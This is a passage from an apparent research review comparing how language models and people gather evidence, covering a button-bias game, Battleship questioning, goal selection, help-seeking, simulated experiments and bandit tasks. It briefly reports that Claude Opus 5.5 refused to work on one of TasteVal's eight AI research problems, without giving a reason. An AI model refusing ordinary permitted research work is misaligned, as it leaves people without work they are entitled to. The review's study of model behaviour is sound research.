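The losses measure how much each player gave up but don't show what it did wrong. To find out, Guiomar and colleagues fitted an equation to every press and final answer, much as other researchers had done for bandit games. The equation starts with the evidence that Bayes' rule would use and includes several ways the player might depart from it.

The player first builds up a memory for each button by adding the evidence from all its presses. A red adds ln 1.8, or 0.59, and a green subtracts 1.61. The memory parameter β sets the weight of each observation:

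- If β is 0, all observations count equally.
- If β is positive, the player is forgetful, and an observation made k rounds ago has a weight of e^(−βk).
- If β is negative, the player is stubborn, and the observation from round u has a weight of e^(β(u − 1)), so the first one counts most.

The probability of pressing a button is then proportional to the exponential of

(m × n / T) × memory + ln(bias) + γ × repeat − θ × hidden

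T is the length of the game, and n is one more than the number of observations so far. The sampling gain m sets how strongly evidence guides the presses as the game goes on. The bias is a fixed preference for a letter, regardless of the evidence. "Repeat" is 1 for the button pressed last, so γ measures perseveration. "Hidden" is 1 for a button the player can't currently see, so θ measures how well the player avoids invalid presses. The final answer follows a shorter rule, κ × memory + ln(bias), with its own set of biases. The sharpness κ sets how reliably the player names the button that its memory favours.

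| Player | Memory β | Sampling gain m | Perseveration γ | Final sharpness κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal player | −0.004 | 3.76 | 0.65 | 10.51 |
| People | 0.081 | 1.74 | 0.06 | 1.71 |
| GPT-5, little or no reasoning | −0.037 | 0.15 | 1.45 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5, extended reasoning | −0.005 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 2.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, little or no reasoning | 0.071 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, extended reasoning | −0.037 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 1.61 |
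| gpt-oss-20b, little or no reasoning | −2.337 | 2.04 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| gpt-oss-20b, extended reasoning | −0.047 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 1.60 |

People forget a little, so by the end of a fifteen-round game their first observation has about a third of the weight of their last. Without extended reasoning, gpt-oss-20b relies mostly on its first observation. Its second has a tenth of the weight of the first, and its third has less than a hundredth, which fits its answer in the example game. With extended reasoning, all eight models give almost equal weight to every observation in the record, which they can reread.

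Reasoning had a similar effect on the final answer. A player with a κ of 1 names each button with a probability equal to its posterior probability of being the biased one, and a player with a higher κ names the most probable button more often. If the only evidence is one red from A and the player has no letter bias, GPT-5's values imply that it names A 33% of the time with little or no reasoning and 53% with extended reasoning, compared with 48% for people.

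The models and people differ in sampling. With extended reasoning, the eight models have sampling gains between 0.45 and 0.79, less than half of people's 1.74. Suppose a two-round game begins with a red from A, and only A and B are visible for the second press. Leaving letter biases aside, people's values give a 75% chance of pressing A again. Gemini 2.5 Pro's give 64% and GPT-5's 60%, not far above the 50% expected from random choice.

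Reasoning also reduced most of the letter biases. When all four buttons are visible and nothing distinguishes them, GPT-5's fitted preference would lead it to press A 52% of the time with little or no reasoning and 30% with extended reasoning, compared with 28% for people. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference would still lead it to press A 51% of the time when it reasoned, yet it sampled best of the eight. Such a preference does no harm on the first press, when every button is equally likely, but it can mislead the player later.

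Across all 36 combinations of model and reasoning level, the fitted parameters accounted for 88% of the variation in inference loss, mostly through κ. They accounted for 69% of the variation in sampling loss, with memory contributing the most and the sampling gain much less. A model that misremembers the evidence will test the wrong favourite, however closely it follows its memory. The low sampling gain still helps to explain why good models sample worse than people.

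The equation is a useful summary but fits some players imperfectly. It gives the optimal player a perseveration of 0.65, although that player has no habits. This is probably because m × n / T is necessarily small early in a long game, while the optimal player follows the evidence closely from the start. The favourite is often the last button pressed, so a tendency to repeat makes up for some of the difference.

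The equation also has no term for directed exploration. A model that deliberately pressed whichever button it had tried least would seem to ignore the evidence and get a low m, and the fit can't distinguish that strategy from careless pressing. Guiomar and colleagues acknowledge that their equation also can't capture sudden changes of strategy and that it reproduces some players' presses imperfectly. The sampling losses don't depend on the equation, because they come directly from the observations.

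### Centaur fails the game

Centaur played close to randomly, even though it was trained on millions of human choices. The larger version lost about 32 points to inference, more than five times as many as people did, and its final sharpness was 0.07, so the evidence hardly affected its answer. It also had the strongest letter bias in the study, with a fitted preference of 83% for pressing A and 73% for naming it. The smaller version did no better at using evidence.

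General reasoning models therefore played more like people than Centaur did, even though Centaur was trained to predict human choices. The comparison is a little unfair because Centaur could not reason at length before answering. Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary assistant of the same size that also answered without extended reasoning, lost about 28 points to inference, so Centaur's failure may come more from answering immediately than from its special training. Still, that training did not make Centaur play a new game as people do, which agrees with the earlier simulations in which it predicted choices well but played badly.

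### Looking inside gpt-oss-20b

The fitted memory changes from round to round, so Guiomar and colleagues looked for similar changes inside a model. They used gpt-oss-20b because its internal activity can be inspected. For 50 games at each reasoning level, they recorded the 2,880 numbers that each of the model's 24 layers produced, averaged over the last five tokens of each round's reasoning. They then trained a linear probe to predict the model's choice from these numbers.

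The probes could predict choices in games they had not been trained on. A probe trained at high reasoning effort failed at low effort, and vice versa, so the model seems to represent its choices differently at the two levels.

The researchers next averaged the layer 1 activity for each choice, which gave four reference points. They then compared these points with the activity during one game in which the favourite changed from C to A. At high effort, the model's activity moved from the reference point for C towards the one for A as the evidence accumulated, but at low effort it stayed near C. The fitted memory had changed in the same way.

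This suggests, but doesn't show, that the model contains something like the fitted memory. The probes predicted the choice, not the evidence behind it. By the last five tokens of its reasoning, a model has often already written the letter of its choice, and the first layer of a language model mostly reflects the words it has just processed. The probes may therefore have detected only the written answer. Their failure across reasoning levels doesn't rule this out, because the short and long explanations end in different wording. The researchers did not test whether changing the activity also changes the choice, which would be a better test.

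### How solid is the sampling gap?

Seven of the eight reasoning models had a significantly higher sampling loss than people. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose loss was 1.3 points higher, with a 95% range from 3.5 points worse than people to 0.9 points better. It was also statistically indistinguishable from people in inference. The sampling result doesn't show that it samples as well as people do, since the range includes a gap almost as large as the 3.6-point average for all eight models. But it does suggest that the gap may not be universal, even among models from 2025.

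These ranges probably understate the uncertainty. Guiomar and colleagues calculated them by resampling individual games, as if all 4,600 human games were independent. But the games came from 46 people, whose success rates ran from about 37% to 77%, so a different group of 46 could have a noticeably different average. The best participant's 77% is above the optimal player's average of 67.8%, so luck, or a larger share of long games, must have helped.

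The interfaces also differed. People couldn't press a hidden button on their screen, while a model could name one and waste the round. Any wasted rounds would add to a model's sampling loss even if its strategy was good. This is unlikely to matter much for GPT-5, which had the second-highest sampling loss of the eight, because its fitted θ of 24 means it almost never chose a hidden button. Invalid presses could explain a little more of the gap for gpt-oss-20b, whose θ is only 3.5.

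People had some advantages. They competed against each other, and they played 100 games in a row with feedback, so they may have learned from practice which presses were useful. But they also had to remember up to fifteen observations, and they still sampled better than the models.

The largest limitation is that all the results come from one version of the game. A weaker bias or more buttons could change how hard sampling is relative to inference, and could also change the effect of reasoning. The researchers used a single version because collecting reliable human data for several would have been expensive.

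### Newer models and the contrast with bandits

Nobody seems to have repeated the button game with models released since 2025. The closest evidence comes from two studies of simulated experiments without human participants. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026), ten models chose experiments to identify how a chemical reaction works. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified the mechanism more often than two standard methods of choosing experiments did. Weaker models were often good at updating their beliefs but less reliable at designing a test, a pattern similar to the one in the button game. However, a program gave the models a measure of how well each candidate mechanism fitted the data, so they didn't have to do much of the inference themselves.

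The other study, *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026), found the reverse. It asked seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, to find a hidden fault in a simulated network of genes. Of the models' experiments, 24.1% could distinguish the true fault from a rival, barely more than the 19.2% expected from random choice. Most investigations included at least one such experiment, but the models still usually named the wrong fault. To use the evidence, they had to work out what each possible fault would have produced, whereas the button game requires little more than counting colours. Good inference in one task therefore doesn't guarantee it in another, and the newer results do not settle whether the sampling gap has closed.

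The gap also differs from the lack of exploration in bandit games, where models often stay with one option and, as Wang and colleagues put it, "exploit hard and re-check little". In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), models that had to choose which of two other agents to rely on likewise settled on one within a few rounds, often the worse one. In the button game, by contrast, the models tested their leading hypothesis too little and pressed buttons that were unlikely to change their answer.

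Advice to explore more could therefore help a model in a bandit game but harm it in the button game. A bandit player who keeps returning to the favourite can miss a better option. In the button game, returning to the favourite tests whether it is wrong, because a single green from it can overturn the answer.

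## Gathering evidence in questions, diagnosis and experiments, 2025 to 2026

In the button game, a player can observe only four things. In richer tasks, a player may have to think up a question, choose what to learn about, decide whether advice is worth its price or design an experiment. Several models did badly at these tasks too. But GPT-5 asked better questions than people did, and by October 2026 AI systems had done better than expert researchers at designing experiments and better than general physicians at working out a diagnosis.

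### What a question is worth

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) uses the board game Battleship to test how players ask questions. Four ships, each two to five squares long, are hidden on an 8 × 8 board. One player, the captain, can fire at a square or ask a yes-or-no question, and a partner who sees the whole board answers. The captain has at most 15 questions and 40 shots. The researchers recorded 126 games played by 42 people in pairs on 18 boards, then had three language models play captain on the same boards.

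They scored each question by its expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce the captain's uncertainty about the board. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Let p be the probability that the true answer is yes, given everything the captain has seen, and let e be the chance that the partner answers wrongly. The gain is

H(e + (1 − 2e)p) − H(e)

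where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability q. The first term is the captain's uncertainty about what the partner will reply. The second is the part of that uncertainty that comes only from the partner's mistakes, and so reveals nothing about the board.

Grand and colleagues set e to 0.1. Suppose the captain asks whether there is a ship in the bottom right corner, and the chance of one is 25%. The chance of hearing yes is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.3. H(0.3) is 0.88 and H(0.1) is 0.47, so the question is expected to provide 0.41 bits of information. A question with an even chance of a yes provides 0.53 bits, the most possible in this game, and a question the captain can already answer provides none.

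The targeting score in the table runs from 0 to 1. It rises as the captain hits more of the ships' squares and wastes fewer shots.

| Captain | Average gain per question, in bits | Questions worth nothing | Questions per game | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | 2.8% | 8.2 | 0.62 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.24 | 18.5% | 14.9 | 0.37 |
| Llama 4 Scout with Bayesian search | 0.49 | 0% | 15.0 | 0.76 |
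| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 14.6% | 14.1 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o with Bayesian search | 0.51 | 0% | 15.0 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.2% | 8.0 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 with Bayesian search | 0.50 | 0% | 7.2 | 0.72 |

The Bayesian search is a program that keeps a large sample of boards consistent with the game so far. The language model proposes several questions, and the program checks each one against the sampled boards to estimate p, then asks the question with the highest gain. It also fires at the square most likely to hold a ship. For Llama and GPT-4o, the program also decided when to ask and when to shoot, but the researchers left this out for GPT-5 because of the cost.

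Without this help, GPT-5 already asked more informative questions than people did, and the search did not significantly improve its play. The two older models improved a great deal, but mostly from better shots. When the program chose only Llama's questions, their average value nearly doubled, to 0.47 bits, but the targeting score rose only from 0.37 to 0.39. When it chose only the shots, the score rose to 0.69. Llama's main weakness was therefore using the answers, whereas the reasoning models in the button game lost more by gathering the wrong evidence.

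People also gained little from their questions. A program that asked no questions and always fired at the square most likely to be a hit scored 0.61, about the same as people who asked eight.

GPT-5 answered the models' questions, while people answered each other's, so the models had a slightly more reliable partner. On a set of test questions, GPT-5 was right 94.0% of the time and people 92.5%, a difference that is probably too small to explain GPT-5's lead.

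Grand and colleagues repeated the experiment, without human players, on a version of Guess Who? with 100 characters and eight questions. The search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 62% to 90%, even though GPT-4o asked no worthless questions without it.

### Choosing what to learn

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares 175 people with 50 runs of each of five models in a potion-brewing game. Players choose their own goals, unlike in Battleship, where the goal is fixed. In each round, the player picks one of six potions, then tries to brew it by choosing two or four ingredients in the right order. After 12 practice rounds, players have 144 rounds to brew whichever potions they like. A surprise test then covers all six recipes.

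| Player | Successful brews while learning | Correct on the test | Rounds with the same potion as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe and kept brewing it. Its median test score was 17%, or one recipe out of six. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because repeating a recipe that works is the best plan if the aim is to fill as many flasks as possible. The instructions did not ask players to learn every recipe, and people got no extra money or course credit for doing so. The score is therefore better evidence of what GPT-5 was aiming for than of how well it could learn.

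That defence doesn't apply to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In every run, it chose the first potion on the list most often, and in most runs it never brewed anything successfully. When Molinaro and colleagues replaced potions and ingredients with acrobatic moves but kept the rules, its success rate while learning rose to 45%. The potion story therefore contributed a lot to its failure in the original game.

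The models did little reasoning in the main experiment, and GPT-5 was at its lowest reasoning setting. Asking for up to 100 words of reasoning before each choice raised GPT-5's test score only to 32%, and GPT-5 repeated potions even more often. Describing a student volunteer for the model to imitate changed little.

Reading the game as text doesn't seem to be the cause either. A newer model, GPT-5.4, played a web version like the one people had used, at medium reasoning effort. It repeated its potion in 84% of rounds and scored 18% on the test. But it also kept trying recipes that had already failed, so it may have had trouble reading or operating the web page.

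### Paying for help at a sure loss

Another way to get information is to ask an expert. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on 2,291 multiple-choice questions. The model could answer each question alone or hand it to an expert of stated accuracy. A correct answer from either earned 1 point, but asking the expert could lower the score by a fixed amount and by a further amount for waiting.

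To maximise the expected score, a model should ask only when

expert's accuracy − cost of asking > chance of answering correctly alone

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a model that is 70% sure of its answer should not give up 0.2 points to consult an expert who is right 80% of the time, because its expected score would fall from 0.7 to 0.6.

At the highest waiting penalty, 1.5 points, a model always scores higher by answering the question itself, however likely it is to be wrong. Asking the expert leaves it with −0.5 points at best, while a wrong answer of its own leaves it with 0. The seven models still asked the expert on 20.8% to 94.1% of questions. In a wider set of 46 models, 16 asked clearly more than half the time at that penalty.

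The models asked for help more often when they were less confident, but they hardly responded to the value of the help. When help was free, raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased asking by 42 to 72 percentage points. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 6. Raising the waiting charge from zero to 0.1 points should have reduced asking by 10 to 16 percentage points, but in four models it increased asking by 12 to 14 percentage points.

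Part of the trouble was arithmetic. All seven models could nearly always tell which of two numbers was larger, but when they had to work out the better option from the accuracies and costs, they chose correctly only 59% to 69% of the time. When the prompt gave both expected scores, this rose to between 83% and nearly 100%. Wording also affected the choices of five models. Adding that the expert would reply after 0 seconds made them ask more often, by as much as 23 points, although the delay had no effect on the score.

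Unlike in the button game, where every press was free and the models pressed the wrong buttons, the models here bought help that cost more than it could gain them. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would do better under the same rules.

### Sixty noisy measurements

A scientist with a promising result can repeat the measurement or try something new. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) built a simulated laboratory called Wellocate to test how models make this choice. The agent searches for the best of 160,000 candidates, each a four-letter string representing a protein variant. It can take up to 60 measurements, in 15 rounds of four, and then names one candidate. Each reading is the candidate's true value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 7.3% of that value.

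Repeating a measurement averages out the noise. Suppose two candidates have true values of 8.0 and 7.6. They appear in the wrong order about 31% of the time with one reading of each, and about 16% of the time with four. But the six extra readings could have gone to six new candidates instead.

New candidates are hard to find because only 7% of the strings work. If the agent orders a string that doesn't work, the program rejects it and the agent has to choose a replacement. After three rejected replacements, the agent loses that measurement. The program never rejects a candidate that has already given a reading.

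Karim and Keon compared five models with simple scripts. One script, the guessing rule, tries one-letter changes to its best candidate so far and re-tests that candidate a fixed number of times per round. Another, the model-guided rule, also estimates how much each letter adds to the value and uses those estimates to pick new candidates. The main experiment used artificial values. A second used real measurements of the protein GB1, with the letters scrambled so that no model could answer from memory. The best possible pick is worth 8.76 in both experiments.

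| Player | Share of re-tests, artificial | Final pick, artificial | Share of re-tests, GB1 | Final pick, GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Guessing rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |
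| Model-guided rule | 38% | 7.93 | 23% | 5.61 |

The first three models lost mainly because they never measured a really good candidate. Even when Karim and Keon made every reading exact, so that a second reading could add nothing, these models spent between half and nearly all of their measurements on repeats. Caution about noise therefore can't be the main reason for their re-testing.

A better explanation is that the models ran out of new candidates to name. In one test, they received a list of ten untried candidates, each one letter away from one of their three best. On the artificial values, this cut the share of re-tests by 18 to 31 percentage points. A summary of past readings, or a note on how the values were built, changed the share by at most five points. On GB1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 had been testing only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates per campaign, and the list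 raised their final picks by more than three units. However, a simple statistical model of the readings had ranked the list, so part of the improvement came from that ranking.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem. On the artificial values, its final pick rested on a single reading in 78% of campaigns, compared with 2% for the guessing rule. Karim and Keon replayed those campaigns and used the last round to re-test the top three candidates. This recovered only about 23% of the model's loss from picking the wrong candidate, because dozens of others still had just one reading.

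On the artificial values, the gap between the models and the scripts is smaller than it looks, because Karim and Keon chose the guessing rule's number of re-tests after the runs to get its best result. The models had no such tuning. With no re-tests, the rule averaged 7.71, about the same as the models. The differences on GB1 are much larger. GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest of the five models, did about as well there as the best script.

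Three of the models ran with reasoning off, and the other two ran at their lowest reasoning setting. The study shows that the models divided their measurements badly for this problem, but it had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would do better.

### Experiments designed by a model and by experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that models can choose experiments well. It sets eight open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The player describes an experiment in words, a separate coding agent runs it on a single graphics processor and reports the result, and the player decides what to try next. Every player uses the same coding agent, so programming skill shouldn't affect the comparison. Each attempt gets 40 hours of processor time.

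The researchers recruited 24 people with relevant research experience, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard. They compared how much processor time the model and the expert who made that attempt needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the model would be twice as efficient. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

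The interval is wide because there were only eight problems and the results differed enormously between them. Opus 5.5 also refused to work on one problem, but leaving it out for everyone hardly changes the figure. The standard was demanding because the model's average over six attempts per problem had to beat the best person. The experts spent 4 to 16 hours beforehand reading about their field, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

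The problems conveniently gave the player a reliable score after each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four problems, telling the player only that a score existed, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts'. With so few problems, the fall could be due to chance. The experts had always seen their scores, so the lower figure probably understates how the model would compare with people who couldn't see theirs.

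### Questions and tests for a diagnosis

A physician also gathers evidence step by step, and each test costs money. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO, which asks questions and orders tests in simulated cases before giving a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for general physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

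MAI-DxO uses several AI "doctors" to propose, debate and check diagnoses, while the system weighs the likely value of each test against its price, according to 박 (2026) in the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. 박 gives the number of hard cases as 304 and the success rate of physicians without reference materials as 22%. Allowing physicians to use books and internet searches cut the system's advantage from nearly fourfold to a little over twofold.

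The same report cites an objection from the news site TechCrunch that specialists or teams normally handle cases this difficult. The advantage over the people who would treat such patients may therefore be smaller. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that the study took place entirely in simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has begun a study with a Boston hospital.

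A correct diagnosis depends on both choosing tests and interpreting their results, so a system that knew more medicine could beat physicians even if it chose tests no better than they did. MAI-DxO reduced the estimated cost of testing to between a third and a half that of existing systems, which suggests that it also chose tests well. TasteVal's score is ambiguous in the same way because it covers both designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. Neither study calculates separate losses for sampling and inference, like those in the button game, so neither shows that the gap in sampling has closed.

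### Why the results differ

These studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison to isolate a cause, but some varied one factor at a time.

The choice of model clearly matters. In Battleship, GPT-4o asked less informative questions than people, while GPT-5 asked better ones. On TasteVal, GPT-4 was 0.03 times as efficient as the experts, and Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient. But recent models don't always do well. GPT-6.1 Sol came out in September 2026, a month before the Wellocate study, and with minimal reasoning it did not clearly improve on a short script.

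The models that did best also reasoned the most. GPT-5 wrote about 257,000 tokens per game of Battleship, roughly eight times as many as GPT-4o, and nearly all the reasoning models on TasteVal ran at their highest setting. Opus 5.0 became more efficient on TasteVal as its reasoning increased. Reasoning had a smaller effect on Wellocate, where switching it on reduced the share of re-tests from 75% to 69% for Opus 4.7 and from 94% to 82% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models still re-tested far more often than the scripts did.

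Scaffolding, the software around a model, can make up for a weak model. With the Bayesian search, Llama 4 Scout beat GPT-5 in 67% of matched Battleship games. MAI-DxO's accuracy figures also measure the whole system, not how well its underlying models would do alone. On TasteVal, by contrast, the scaffolding probably made little difference. Opus 4.8 was 0.80 times as efficient as the experts when it wrote and ran its own code, and 0.84 times as efficient when it worked through the coding agent.

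Prior knowledge may be the largest difference, though none of the studies tests it directly. A model can have read a great deal about diseases and training neural networks, but nothing about which button is biased or which scrambled letters make a good protein. Such knowledge can replace some observations, because a researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description of each one and the earlier results. The error of the best predictions was about halfway between the error from simply guessing the previous score and the smallest error that random variation allows.

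The studies also differ in what they compare the models with. GPT-5 did better than online volunteers at a game, Opus 5.5 did better than the best of two or more specialists on each problem, and MAI-DxO did better than generalists on cases meant for specialists. Wellocate and the help-seeking study compared models only with calculated or scripted standards. The models in those two studies fell short of good play, but people might too.

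### Better than people, or like people

A model can surpass people at gathering evidence while going about it differently. In Battleship, GPT-5 asked about as many questions as people did and, like them, saved some for later in the game. But when Grand and colleagues arranged all the questions by meaning, people's and models' questions formed overlapping but distinct groups.

In the potion game, Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated potions and chose easy ones about as often as people did, but it learned all six recipes in nearly every run, while people's test scores varied widely. Molinaro and colleagues also measured how far each run was from the most similar person across several aspects of goal selection combined. For all five models, this distance was significantly greater than the distance between a person and the most similar other person.

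Language models can also share people's mistakes. In a second game that Molinaro and colleagues used, players fill a net with one kind of sea animal and lose their progress if they switch to another. People stay with their first choice after switching has become the better option. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B did this about as much as people, and GPT-5 did it more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned its first choice in only 10 of 40 runs, while Centaur, which was trained to imitate people, switched too soon.

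TasteVal describes a human habit that models would do well to copy. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it had less basis for telling a real improvement from luck. Its estimated efficiency was still about 1.7 times the experts', with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 3.81.

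## Explanations of the gap and attempts to close it

In bandit games, language models often settle on one option too early. In the button game, they press buttons that are unlikely to change their answer. The causes researchers have suggested are greedy choice, misleading option names and a lack of practice in gathering evidence, but none that they have tested explains both problems. Several remedies have made models more successful, but nobody has shown that any of them makes a model choose more like a person.

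### Greedy choice

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested three sizes of Gemma 2, an open Google model from 2024, on bandit games with 50 rounds. When the models wrote out their reasoning in games with ten buttons, the two larger ones tried about 6.5 buttons on average and the smallest tried 4, and they tried hardly any new ones after the tenth round. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 2.5. The models were greedy, meaning they kept returning to the best of the few buttons they had tried.

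When most entries in the record were for one button, the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose that button 96% of the time, even if its rewards were low. The largest model, with 27 billion, did so 14% of the time. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this tendency comes from learning to predict text. Binz and Schulz suspected a similar cause when GPT-3 preferred the familiar machine.

The researchers tested whether the largest model lacked a good strategy or failed to follow one by telling it to write out the upper confidence bound algorithm, calculate each button's score and then choose. Its calculation identified the right button in 87% of cases, but after a correct calculation it pressed that button only 21% of the time. It pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried 58% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 64%). These two choices can differ only when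 the best-scoring button is one the model has never tried, so in those cases the model had calculated that it should try a new button but pressed one it had tried before.

Greedy choice can't explain models' poor choices in the button game, where the best policy is to press the button that seems most likely to be biased. A gap between knowing and doing might explain them, since models with extended reasoning usually named the right button at the end but often pressed others along the way. However, a model can know which button is most likely to be biased without knowing that it is the best one to test. Researchers could check this by telling models to press the most likely button each time and seeing whether they do.

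Two other explanations have less support. The evidence that models decide too early is weak, and a shortage of computation is unlikely because gpt-oss-20b wrote long reasoning before each press.

### Names that carry expectations

The name of an option can also stop a model from exploring. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, used a ten-round game with three options that always gave 75, 50 and 25 points. In one version they named the options "Highest Reward", "Intermediate Reward" and "Lowest Reward". In another they swapped the names of the best and worst options, and in a third they used random strings such as "f4tjo5". The table shows regret on a scale where 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 means always choosing the worst.

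| Model | Accurate names | Swapped names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

A player who tries every option once and then stays with the best loses 75 points (25 + 50) out of a possible 500, a regret of 0.15. The upper confidence bound algorithm, which ignores names, had exactly the same regret. With accurate names, Qwen3-32B did better only because it relied on them and never tried another option, and this reliance ruined its score when the names were wrong.

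Trusting a name can be reasonable. With these payoffs, a player who stays with "Highest Reward" loses nothing if the names are accurate and 500 points if they are swapped, while a player who tries every option once loses 75 points either way. Trusting the names therefore scores higher on average if the player is more than 85% sure of them. People might well make the same choice, but the study had no human participants.

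Austin and colleagues also limited Qwen and OLMo to 150 tokens of reasoning and ran only ten games per condition. Gemini, which could reason freely, was much less affected in this game, but its regret rose to 0.56 when it had to recommend clothes for the weather and the payoffs contradicted common sense.

When names were swapped, warning Qwen3-32B that names might be misleading lowered its regret from 0.79 to 0.47. Adding an instruction to explore lowered it further, to about 0.25. When names were accurate, the warning and instruction together raised its regret from 0 to about 0.17.

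Whether payoffs are positive or negative also affects models' choices. When 100 points were subtracted from every payoff, which leaves the best strategy unchanged, OLMo's regret with swapped names fell from 0.79 to 0.28. Models were much more likely to try another option after a negative payoff, probably because negative numbers usually mean bad results in their training text.

The options' names explain little of the gap in the button game, where they were only letters, although several models favoured A. Names may matter more in richer tasks. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did far better in the potion game when acrobatic moves replaced the potions.

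### Too little practice in choosing what to observe

Binz and Schulz conjectured of GPT-3 that predicting text does not teach a model to explore. This may also apply to reasoning models, because much of their reasoning training uses questions that already contain all the necessary information, which gives them little practice in deciding what to find out. Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) similarly note in *Training a Generally Curious Agent* that most naturally occurring data lacks the structure needed to model interactions.

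This is still a hypothesis. It fits the results of the button game, where extended reasoning improved inference more than it improved sampling. But the small recurrent networks that learned by acting also lacked directed exploration, so practice alone may not be enough. A proper test would train one copy of a base model on complete questions and another on tasks that require gathering evidence, then compare their sampling losses. Nobody seems to have run this test.

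### Copying an algorithm that explores well

In *EVOLvE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash to imitate the upper confidence bound algorithm. They ran the algorithm on many bandit games, recorded its choice in each round, and trained the model to predict each choice from the preceding history of play.

A player's win rate is the share of its comparisons with other models and prompts in which it earned significantly more. Fine-tuning raised the win rate from 27.7% to 65.6%. The larger Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 60.0% at best without fine-tuning, and the algorithm itself reached 90.6%. Ties do not count as wins, and these figures rank the players without showing how many points separated them.

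Some of the gain carried over to harder games. After training only on easy games with five options, the model had a win rate of 48.4% on hard games with twenty options, compared with 34.0% for the untrained model given a summary of past results. In a film-recommendation task, where the best choice depends on the user, the fine-tuned model reached 89.3% on new users, close to the algorithm's 96.4%, but a program gave it the estimated value and uncertainty bonus of every film.

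That help did much less for an untrained model in ordinary bandit games. Like Gemma 2, Gemini 1.5 Flash did not make use of the information it was given, which was nearly everything it needed to choose well. It had only to add two numbers for each option and pick the largest total, yet it chose the best option in 16.8% of 1,000 rounds. It did so 10.7% of the time with a plain summary, and the algorithm did so 65.0% of the time.

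Copying this algorithm makes a model more successful when payoffs are fixed, but probably doesn't make it more human-like. People beat the algorithm in the slot-machine game with drifting payoffs, so a model that copied it faithfully would do worse than people in that game.

### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model makes its own choices, and training makes the choices that earned more reward more likely. Schmied and colleagues trained the smallest Gemma 2 this way on ten-button games. Its regret fell, and after an initial drop, its coverage rose by about 12 percentage points. When they added a reward of 1 each time the model tried a new button, coverage reached 70%, compared with 50% without that reward.

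Making the models try every button once at the start worked even better. With that rule, the largest Gemma 2 almost matched the upper confidence bound algorithm without any extra training, so the model could evidently use the results once it had some from every button.

In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined what such training teaches. They trained versions of Qwen 2.5 7B on games with five options and 50 rounds, then tested them on games of 300 rounds. One version learned from the payoffs, another from worked examples of the upper confidence bound calculation, and a third from a reward for each choice that matched the one that algorithm would make.

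| Player | Chose the best option | Chose the option with the best record | Games without the best option in the last 150 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
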